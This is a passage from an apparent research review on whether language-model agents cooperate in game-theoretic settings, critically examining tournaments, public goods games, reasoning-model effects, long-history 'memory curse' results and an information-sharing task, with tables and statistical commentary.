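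Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this logic closely. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most in the tournament that rewarded cooperation least, and its copies there had died out by the third phase. Gemini grew from 2 players to 16. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Players who defect against one another earn 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating, so selection had lowered scores across the whole population.

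This suggests that better strategic reasoning makes a model's cooperation depend more on its incentives, which would raise cooperation in long relationships and eliminate it in short ones. But the evidence is thin, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and GPT-4o-mini, the newer OpenAI model, showed no such sensitivity. Cooperation rates also depend on the other players in the population. In another tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, where most players were language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 92.5 per cent of the time.

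### Strategies written in advance

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models for each move. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies before play began, partly because language models often miss simple patterns when they choose move by move. Users can also inspect a written strategy to see how an agent will behave before deploying it.

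Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 strategies with each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. GPT-4o then turned both models' strategy descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs that Payne and Alloui-Cros used.

The researchers then applied a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size. The process starts with 12 players, four of each attitude. Every player plays a match against every other, each time using a strategy newly drawn from the 25 for its attitude. The program picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. The cycle repeats until all 12 players share one attitude. If attitude had no effect on payoffs, each would take over in about 33 per cent of runs, so a share well below that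 means that selection works against the attitude.

Aggressive strategies took over in 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and in 4 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4o's aggressive strategies played its cooperative ones, they earned 2.09 points a round and the cooperative ones earned 1.55. But the cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round from one another, so they came out ahead over all their matches, which kept the aggressive strategies from taking over more often.

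The prompt sets the attitude, so the takeover shares compare how well a model writes cooperative strategies with how well it writes aggressive ones. They don't measure how cooperative the model is. The neutral strategies are better evidence of disposition, because there the prompt leaves the attitude to the model. Both models' neutral strategies cooperated with each other in almost every round.

### The same test on 2025 and 2026 models

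In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (May 2026), Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment on four later models. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over. "Revised" means that the model criticised its own strategy and then rewrote it. The last two columns cover populations that started with eight aggressive players and two of each of the other kinds. If attitude had no effect, aggressive strategies would take over 67 per cent of the time in these populations. The figures for the two older models come from Willis and colleagues.

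| Model | Equal start | Equal start, revised | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 19% | 66% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 16% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 4% | 22% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 23% | 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 21% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 27% | 36% | 62% |

From an equal start, aggressive strategies were at a disadvantage for every model, old and new. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first column. GPT-5.4 Mini had fewer aggressive takeovers than GPT-4o, but it belongs to a smaller class of model, so the two are not directly comparable. There is no evidence here that newer models have lost the ability to write successful cooperative strategies.

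Zúñiga Bolívar instead counts the combinations of model and prompt in which the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others, and finds 10 of 12. This count is less informative than the aggressive share, because cooperative and neutral strategies often behave almost identically, and which of them takes over is then largely luck. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the basic prompt, the cooperative and neutral attitudes were only 4 runs apart out of 500.

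Those 500 runs also make the results look more certain than they are. Each model wrote only one set of strategies per prompt, and every run drew on that set. More runs give a more precise estimate of how selection acts on these strategies, but they do not show how much another 75 strategies from the same model would differ.

### Self-critique and better aggression

Willis and colleagues found that letting a model criticise and rewrite its strategies helped the aggressive ones most, and warned that this could make aggression more viable. Zúñiga Bolívar found the same with all four later models, dividing the aggressive strategies' average payoff by the cooperative strategies' average, so that a ratio of 1 means they do equally well. Revision raised the ratio from 0.61 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.81 to 0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The payoffs that Willis and colleagues report imply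 a smaller rise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.60 to 0.80, so the newer Claude model seems to have revised its strategies more effectively. That looks like an effect of capability, though the comparison involves only one pair of models.

The payoffs show that the aggressive strategies improved mainly by cooperating more. Claude Sonnet 4.6's original aggressive strategies earned 1 point a round against each other, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After revision they earned 2.43. Its cooperative strategies also earned more against the revised aggressive strategies, 2.77 points a round compared with 1.89 against the originals. The same was true of all six models in the table except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

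The warning needs qualifying because a population of revised aggressive strategies can be much better off than one of the crude originals, even though the revised strategies take over more often from an equal start. Revision apparently moves the model away from constant defection, which is a poor way to earn points. The share of aggressive takeovers can therefore rise while the harm from each one falls, so the share alone is a poor measure of social damage.

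Random errors hurt cooperation in a simpler way. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggressive strategies given an equal start took over more often for all four later models and with every prompt. Strategies that resemble tit-for-tat retaliate against accidental defections, which reduces the gains from mutual cooperation. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors also help aggressors by making their occasional defections look like mistakes.

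### Developers, and who wrote the code

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of these outcomes, ahead of its generation. The first column of the table offers little support for this. Among the four later models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro stands out, at 14 per cent, and it differs from Google's other model as much as from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, are just as far apart. Developers' rankings also change from study to study. OpenAI's model came last in the donor game, while GPT-5.4 Mini had the fewest aggressive takeovers in this study after revision. Affonso's comparison of 25 models, which choose each move themselves, is a much stronger test of developer effects.

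Another problem with the May experiment was that a model from each developer turned that developer's strategies into programs, so a model that wrote poor code could have looked like a poor strategist. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), an August study of four Chinese models, fixed this by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code. Zúñiga Bolívar attributes the same flaw to the original experiment, but Willis and colleagues had used a single model, GPT-4o, for all their coding.

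The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over from an equal start, with and without random errors.

| Model | Developer | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 9% | 42% |

Without errors, the Chinese models average 5 per cent, the same as the four Western models from May. Qwen and Kimi differ significantly from GLM and DeepSeek, which Zúñiga Bolívar reads as a tentative division between developers whose models resist aggression and those whose models yield to it. But Qwen goes from the lowest share to the highest in the second column, where errors are included, and this undermines that reading. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated, so without errors they earned only about 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection, while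 the cooperators earned 3 from one another. Errors presumably removed most of that disadvantage.

The study also tested how much the choice of coder matters. When DeepSeek V4 rewrote the code for about a tenth of the strategies, the aggressive shares moved by at most 4 percentage points. The number of combinations in which the cooperative attitude won most often rose from 6 of 12 to 9 of 12, because many had been near-ties with the neutral attitude. The paper compares this with a Western figure of 9 of 12, but the May paper now gives 10. Neither count can support a claim that Chinese models cooperate less. Because the August study used only one model per developer, it can't show how capability affects cooperation.

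### Larger groups

All of these populations played in pairs, where an agent can respond to a defection by defecting against the player responsible. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups and found much worse results. The agents played a public goods game, a common-pool resource game, and a game in which the whole group earned a bonus if at least half its members contributed. After each round, agents learned only how many players had cooperated, not which ones.

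Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote the strategies. The prompts asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, using four different words for each. The researchers then simulated 512 users, each of whom used one model with one attitude. From time to time, a user compared earnings with a random other user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude the more that user had earned. When agents met in groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and the population ended up earning a small part of what it could have. Populations whose agents met in groups of four did better.

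The public goods game shows why group size matters. The program doubles contributions, so a contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. In a group of any size, a free-rider earns one unit more per round than a contributor. Collective strategies can spread only if collective agents often end up together, because a group of only contributors earns twice as much as a group of only free-riders. If half the population is collective, 1 in 16 random groups of four will consist only of collective agents, while the chance for a group of 64 is practically zero.

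Retaliation fails in large groups too. An agent that sees only the number of cooperators cannot single out a defector, and if it stops contributing, it hurts everyone. The agents also had no contracts or mediators like those Tewolde and colleagues tested. Some real situations are much like this. Willis and colleagues mention programs collecting training data for language models, which competed so aggressively for content from small code-hosting sites that they knocked some of the sites offline.

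The bad outcome in groups of 64 and the good outcome in populations of 12 are therefore compatible, because they come from different games. They show that a model's success at cooperating in pairs does not predict what happens among many anonymous agents.

Zúñiga Bolívar's May paper cites the large-group study for a different finding, that newer models make outcomes worse for society. That would be direct evidence of a harmful trend, but the study's current version, from a May 2026 workshop, no longer contains the claim, and the three recent models it tests could not support it. An earlier version compared six models, from the small, dated Mistral 7B to Claude Haiku 4.5. In groups of 64, Claude Haiku 4.5 instructed to exploit others came out ahead in nearly every simulation. Claude's collective strategies were also the only ones to get the best possible result from the shared resource at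 every group size. In that version, Willis and colleagues argued that good outcomes in complex situations require strong reasoning models, and that these models are also the most effective exploiters. On that account, capability makes a model better at acting on whichever attitude the user asks for, and competition among users decides which attitude spreads.

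## Reasoning models in public goods games: the case that capability erodes cooperation

In many of the selection experiments, researchers prompted models to take a particular attitude. Two studies from 2025 left the attitude open, and both found that reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones. This is the main evidence that capability erodes cooperation, since companies train models to reason in order to make them better at hard problems.

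### A common fund with optional punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally. An agent's earnings from this stage are

*e* − *c* + 1.6 × *C* / *N*

where *e* is the 20 tokens, *c* is the agent's own contribution, *C* is the total that its group contributes, and *N* is the number of agents in the group.

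If all seven agents contribute everything, the fund grows from 140 to 224 tokens and each agent receives 32. If one agent keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, the fund grows from 120 to 192 tokens, each share is about 27.4, and the free-rider ends up with 47.4. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider gains 15.4 tokens, the other six lose 4.6 each, and the group is 12 tokens poorer.

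Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups with separate funds. In one group, members see what the others contributed and can then reward or punish them. Each agent has a second set of 20 tokens for this stage, which members of the other group keep. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1. A punishment costs 1 token and takes 3 from the recipient. If the six contributors in the example each spend one token on punishing the free-rider, it loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained. But punishing brings the punisher no immediate return, so a selfish agent would leave it to the others. Counting the second set of tokens, a round is worth 52 tokens to each agent if all contribute everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

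The agents can't talk to one another, and the program reshuffles their ID numbers every round, so no agent can build a reputation. The table shows results for models from 2024 and January 2025. "Free-riding" is the share of decisions in which an agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
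| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

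The four ordinary models are in the top rows, and the reasoning models are in the rest. The game copies a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama did. People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse.

### Two weaknesses in the table

Every reasoning model in the table came from OpenAI, while the ordinary models came from three developers. The most striking contrast, between Llama and o1-mini, is therefore also one between Meta and OpenAI. Among OpenAI's models alone, the ordinary ones contributed 13.7 and 14.9 tokens and the reasoning ones between 5.4 and 12.6. This gap is smaller than the one between Llama and o1-mini, and o3-mini at high effort came within about a token of GPT-4o.

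The second weakness is that o3-mini, the only model in the study whose reasoning effort the researchers could adjust, contributed more as effort increased, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. If reasoning itself eroded cooperation, its contributions should have fallen. However, the last figure comes from a single run, because high-effort runs were expensive, and o1-preview's figure also comes from a single run. The seven agents in a run react to one another for 15 rounds, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent observations would, and the rise is only suggestive.

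The extra contributions at high effort did not leave the agents better off either. The agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. With contributions of 12.6 tokens, each agent should have earned about 47.5. Punishment is the only part of the rules that destroys tokens, so each agent must have lost more than 10 tokens a round to it, while gaining only 7.5 from the fund.

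The paper's title says that reasoning models "become free-riders", which best describes o1-mini, whose groups started out contributing and gradually stopped. In groups of o3-mini at low and medium effort, members mostly stuck to a fixed contribution of around 10 tokens, half of what they had, whatever the others did. This is a poor result for the group, but it is hardly free-riding.

The prompts asked every model, including the ordinary ones, to justify each decision in writing and to "reason deeply" when choosing a group. The study therefore compares models trained to reason at length with models that were only asked to give reasons.

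Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these justifications into 15 types. Arguments for free-riding appeared in 28.3 per cent of contribution decisions in the group that drifted towards defection, and in 0.1 per cent of those by the cooperative models. But the cooperative models also appealed to higher payoffs in 84.5 per cent of their contribution decisions. One Llama agent explained that contributing all its tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so this is wrong unless the contribution earns rewards or changes what others do. The agent mentioned both possibilities, but some of Llama's cooperation may still rest on a mistake about the payoffs, and so give the false reassurance that Tilli warned about.

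Changing the multiplier made little difference to the gap between the two models. Llama contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, and o1-mini never contributed more than about a quarter. A player earns more by keeping its tokens at all three values, so one would expect this result if Llama gives by habit and o1-mini plays mostly selfishly. The wording of the prompt mattered more, as o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent when the prompt described a community project in which members invest. Each of these variations was run only once.

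### The same family with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado dealt with the first weakness by comparing an ordinary and a reasoning version from each of five model families. In their public goods game, each of four players either contributes 100 points or keeps them. The program doubles the contributions and shares them equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

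| Family | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

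The reasoning version cooperated less in all ten comparisons, so OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation for the earlier result. But the size of the drop varied between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching on extended thinking lowered Claude's cooperation by 4 points and Qwen's by 100. The effect of reasoning therefore probably depends on what a developer has trained the model to consider while it reasons.

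Comparing the two DeepSeek models reveals little about how reasoning affects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because V3, the model without extended reasoning, already defected in 97 of 100 runs. Later tests of contracts and mediators found that more recent models can also defect without extended reasoning.

Fear of exploitation can't fully explain why the reasoning versions cooperated less. A player might defect in the prisoner's dilemma out of fear that its partner will defect, but in a third game, the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no decision to make. The reasoning versions still gave less in all five families. GPT-4o gave 50 points on average and o1 gave 42, while Qwen's gifts fell from 50 points to 10.

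Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason by changing only the prompt. In the public goods game, the model cooperated in 96 per cent of runs when it answered in a single step. When the prompt required five or six written steps, the rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it was 33 per cent. The model was the same throughout, so differences in training cannot explain the drop. In the paper's example, however, GPT-4o's fifth step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to pursue points. Writing out steps may therefore have led the model to supply a goal that the prompt left open.

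In another test, GPT-4o gave an answer and was then told to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and answer again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7 per cent. This result is weaker evidence, because asking the model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may have learned to compete, since some of the techniques and tests behind them come from contests such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test this explanation. If training in reasoning does have this side effect, Claude's small decline suggests that it can be avoided.

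Reasoning had no consistent effect on models' willingness to enforce norms. When a participant took points from somebody else, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98 of 100 runs and o1 in 59. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished the offender every time, slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

### When defecting is the right answer

A player who cares only about points should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so o1's 16 per cent cooperation rate may be better play than GPT-4o's 95. Li and Shirado tried to avoid this problem by not saying whether the game would be repeated. Their prompt describes "future interaction", the level of trust and the best strategies as uncertain. With their payoffs, and a partner that never forgives a defection, cooperating earns more points than defecting only when the chance of another round is above one half.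 The prompt gives no probability, so neither choice is a clear mistake. The one-shot results show a change in how models behave, but they can't show that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating when it would benefit them.

The repeated public goods game is more informative. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four in every possible mix, and each group played ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals appear to be the group's gain over what its members would have had if they had kept all their points, which can be at most 4,000. Each contribution adds 100 points to that gain, so the totals correspond to cooperation rates of about 98 and 19 per cent. Because the totals follow directly from the cooperation rates, they are not separate evidence that cooperation benefits the group.

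Here defection did hurt the defectors. From the second round on, the o1 agents knew they were playing with the same group, yet they kept contributing only about 20 per cent of the time. If the others contribute until someone defects, contributing is in an agent's own interest as long as the chance of another round is above one third. But as in the fishery, this works only if the agent expects the others to contribute too. An agent that contributes alone gets back 50 of its 100 points. A group that starts with mostly defectors can therefore stay that way even if every member would prefer the cooperative outcome.

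In groups that mixed o1 and GPT-4o agents, the o1 agents earned more, at least in the early rounds, because they kept their points and still shared in what the GPT-4o agents contributed. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less, and the o1 agents contributed a little more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent. Groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

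The agents could not talk to each other in either of the 2025 studies, which probably made it harder to escape mutual defection. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), reasoning models never cooperated without help, but coordinated perfectly once they could exchange non-binding messages. This suggests that models defect partly because they are unsure what the others will do, though messages alone would not remove a selfish player's reason to defect in a true one-shot dilemma.

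Later models also respond to reasons for cooperating in a one-shot game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt gave a score for how similar the other player was. Of nine models, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But six of them cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it passed a point somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. A respectable argument for doing so is that two players who reason identically will make the same choice, and both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A model that defects in the standard game may therefore be following the stated payoffs, with no general preference for defection.

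### Longer histories and written reasoning

Ten rounds may be too few to show how agents treat each other over a long relationship. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds with seven open-weight models. Its prompts state a 99 per cent chance of another round and tell the agents to maximise their long-run total payoff. Under these instructions, even a selfish player does better with reciprocal cooperation than with mutual defection, so agents that persistently defect on each other are failing at the goal they were given.

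The researchers varied how many past rounds the prompt displayed, from none to 80, in four games: a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Li and Shirado's, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount between 2 and 5. Both receive the lower amount, but the player who named it gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2. Each player is tempted to name slightly less than the other, although their combined payoff is highest when both name 5.

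In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as models were shown more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when shown the last two rounds, but only 20.6 per cent when shown the last 80. This lowered its earnings from 189 to 114 points a round. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent at every history length of two rounds or more.

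Larger size did little to prevent cooperation from falling. Unlike the smaller GPT-OSS model, GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma once it could see at least one past round. But in the public goods game, its cooperation fell from 75.4 per cent with two visible rounds to 4 per cent with 80. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation held steady in that game but collapsed in the trust game.

A long record could harm cooperation because the prompt is too long for the model to handle well, or because of what the record contains. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The harm therefore comes mainly from the content. A defection stays in view for many rounds and gives the agents a reason to retaliate, and each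 retaliation adds another defection to the record.

The study also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning with agents that gave only a decision. The table shows cooperation rates in two of the settings.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no history: decision only | With reasoning | Public goods, 80 rounds: decision only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9% | 2.7% | 0% | 53.0% |
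| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% | 47.4% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8% | 42.3% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 36.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% | 54.4% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 81.7% | 100% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 37.2% | 100% | 97.9% |

Without history, written reasoning lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for all seven models, which closely matches Li and Shirado's one-shot result. But when the prompt showed just one earlier round, every model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time, with or without written reasoning. Players who can't see earlier choices can't reward or punish them, so defecting is the better choice without history but a poor one with it. Reasoning apparently made the models more sensitive to this difference. The match with theory isn't perfect, because the prompt without history still told agents that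 the other player would later see their choices.

With 80 rounds of history, the effect of reasoning was less uniform. Across all four games, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, raised it in 4, and made no difference in 7. Only eight of the declines exceeded 10 percentage points, and each figure comes from three runs. The largest decline was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only a decision but cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. In the public goods game, reasoning raised Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate from zero to 53 per cent. Cooperation can also decline without written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent without it as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds.

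The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than whether it reasons at all. In the combinations that stayed cooperative, the written reasoning contained more words about the future and mutual benefit, and fewer about risk and past betrayal. To test whether this style itself affects cooperation, Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B further training on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game, from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game, and from 16.6 to 95.9 per cent in the traveller's dilemma.

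This is encouraging, but 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate, or even just to choose the option labelled A0. In the prompts in the paper's appendix, A0 is the cooperative option in every game except the traveller's dilemma, where it is the least cooperative. The improvement in the traveller's dilemma is therefore the best evidence that the model learned something more general, although some runs at other history lengths still ended in undercutting.

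Training can evidently improve a model's long-run cooperation, but it may also worsen it. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training amplifies the memory curse. If so, part of the problem comes from the same training stage that makes models useful as assistants.

### Newer reasoning models

Comparisons from 2026 don't consistently reproduce the drop. Affonso tested three models with and without thinking across ten games. Thinking improved strategic depth in all three, measured in games that reward anticipating other players' moves, but its effect on cooperation varied by developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as much either way. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because V3 almost never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, which left little room for a drop, and Affonso's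 figures cover a much wider set of games.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) measured how close groups of agents came to the best result for the whole group. Thinking models were no further from it on average than other models, and asking models to reason step by step had no effect. Larger models did somewhat worse, however, so capability may reduce cooperation apart from any effect of reasoning. The lack of a reasoning effect is also weak evidence about public goods games, because only 2.4 per cent of results in those games came near the group's optimum, which left little cooperation for reasoning to reduce.

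Average cooperation rates can also obscure the effect of reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) paired Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all used as reasoning models, with partners that followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy. The models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. Non-reasoning models showed the same pattern but tended to respond less to the partner's strategy. The reasoning models also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is best for both players, while non-reasoning models sometimes failed to. The harmony test had only one run per model and condition, but it rules out a blanket tendency to defect. If reasoning mainly makes cooperation more conditional on the partner's behaviour, the same models could show cooperation rising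 with capability against generous partners and falling against extortionate ones.

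## Helping when help is free: separating ability from willingness

In the games described so far, a player who cares only about points often has good reason to defect, so a low cooperation rate may be correct play. Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed that reason in their information-sharing task, where an agent loses nothing by helping. They also automated parts of the task to find out whether groups fell short because the agents lacked the ability to cooperate or the willingness.

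### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

Ten copies of one model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, which earns $10,000, and then gets a new one. A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes.

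An agent's own revenue depends only on how many tasks it submits. Sending a piece to another agent does not change that number, and the sender keeps its copy. A purely selfish agent therefore has no direct reason to send or to withhold, so this is not a social dilemma. An agent that follows the prompt should send whatever others ask for, because the prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

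A selfish agent might still hold back a piece to trade for one it needs. But bargaining delays the group's work, and if all ten agents wait for another to send first, none of them finishes a task.

For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. It takes two rounds per task, one to gather the pieces and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each should therefore finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds, and the program averaged 204. The results below are shares of that average.

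### Automating half of the exchange

In one variant, a program requests every missing piece from the agents that hold it. The agents only have to reply and submit, so a poor result should mean they aren't sharing. In the other variant, the program answers every request truthfully. The agents only have to ask and submit, so a poor result should mean they can't organise their own work. The table gives averages over five runs per model.

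| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents did almost everything right when a program handled the sharing, but completed only 15 per cent of the possible tasks when they had to do the sharing themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in both variants, and lost somewhat more through its own requests and submissions than through its replies. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both, so willingness alone would not have helped it much.

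The study's most quoted comparison is between o3, which scored 17 per cent, and the weaker o3-mini, which scored 50 per cent. That gap disappears in the variant meant to isolate cooperation, where the two models scored 15 and 17 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Scores in that variant differed most clearly by developer. OpenAI's four models scored between 15 and 30 per cent, and the four models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek scored between 71 and 99 per cent.

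### Why o3-mini did worse with less to do

When requests were automated, the o3-mini group's output fell from 103 tasks to 35, and GPT-5-mini's output halved. The drop for o3-mini was unexpected because its agents had answered 95 per cent of the requests they received in the baseline, so a program that asked for everything should have got nearly everything.

Detailed figures in the paper's appendix show that sharing was only part of the problem, although the appendix does not explain the drop. With requests automated, o3-mini's response rate fell to 77 per cent. If each request had a 77 per cent chance of success and the program repeated failed requests every round, gathering four pieces would take about two rounds instead of one. A task would then take about three rounds instead of two, and the group would still reach roughly two-thirds of perfect play.

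The agents also submitted less of their finished work. In the baseline, they submitted 95 per cent of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, but with requests automated, they submitted only 61 per cent. Unwillingness to help can't explain this drop, because an agent earns revenue when it submits and waiting helps nobody. Waiting also slows later work, because an agent gets no new task until it submits an old one. The same model clearly knew how to submit, since it submitted every finished task when a program handled the replies.

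The agents may have been so overloaded with requests that they lost track of their own tasks. Each agent needs about seven missing pieces at the start, so under automation the average agent receives about seven requests in the first round alone. Agents in other studies also struggle to turn messages into results. In *SILO-BENCH* (2026), agents communicated actively but failed to combine what they had learned, and no group of more than 50 agents succeeded on the hardest tasks. Another possibility is that o3-mini shares more readily when a request comes with an offer or a friendly message, which an automated request may lack. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

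The response rate is also unreliable. When replies were automated, the program answered every request, so every model's rate should have been 100 per cent, but the appendix gives figures from 73 to 114 per cent. Another appendix table gives o3-mini's baseline response rate as 70.5 per cent instead of 95, with the same number of completed tasks. Yadav and colleagues evidently counted responses in more than one way. Their results therefore show that several models fail when they have to handle other agents' requests, but the size of the failure does not measure how unwilling they are, and unwillingness may not be the main cause of o3-mini's failure.

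### What eight models can show about a trend

Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They compared each model's output with its score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and found a correlation of 0.16, on a scale from −1 (a perfect linear decrease) to 1 (a perfect linear increase). The correlation is not statistically significant, but with only eight models, even a strong trend could easily go undetected.

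A confidence interval shows how strong a trend the data leave open. Correlations can't go beyond 1 or −1, so statisticians usually convert them to a scale without limits, called Fisher's *z*, before calculating the interval:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + 0.16) / (1 − 0.16)) ≈ 0.161

The standard error on this scale depends only on the number of models:

1 / √(8 − 3) ≈ 0.447

The 95 per cent interval is 0.161 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.715 to 1.038. Converted back to correlations, it runs from about −0.61 to 0.78.

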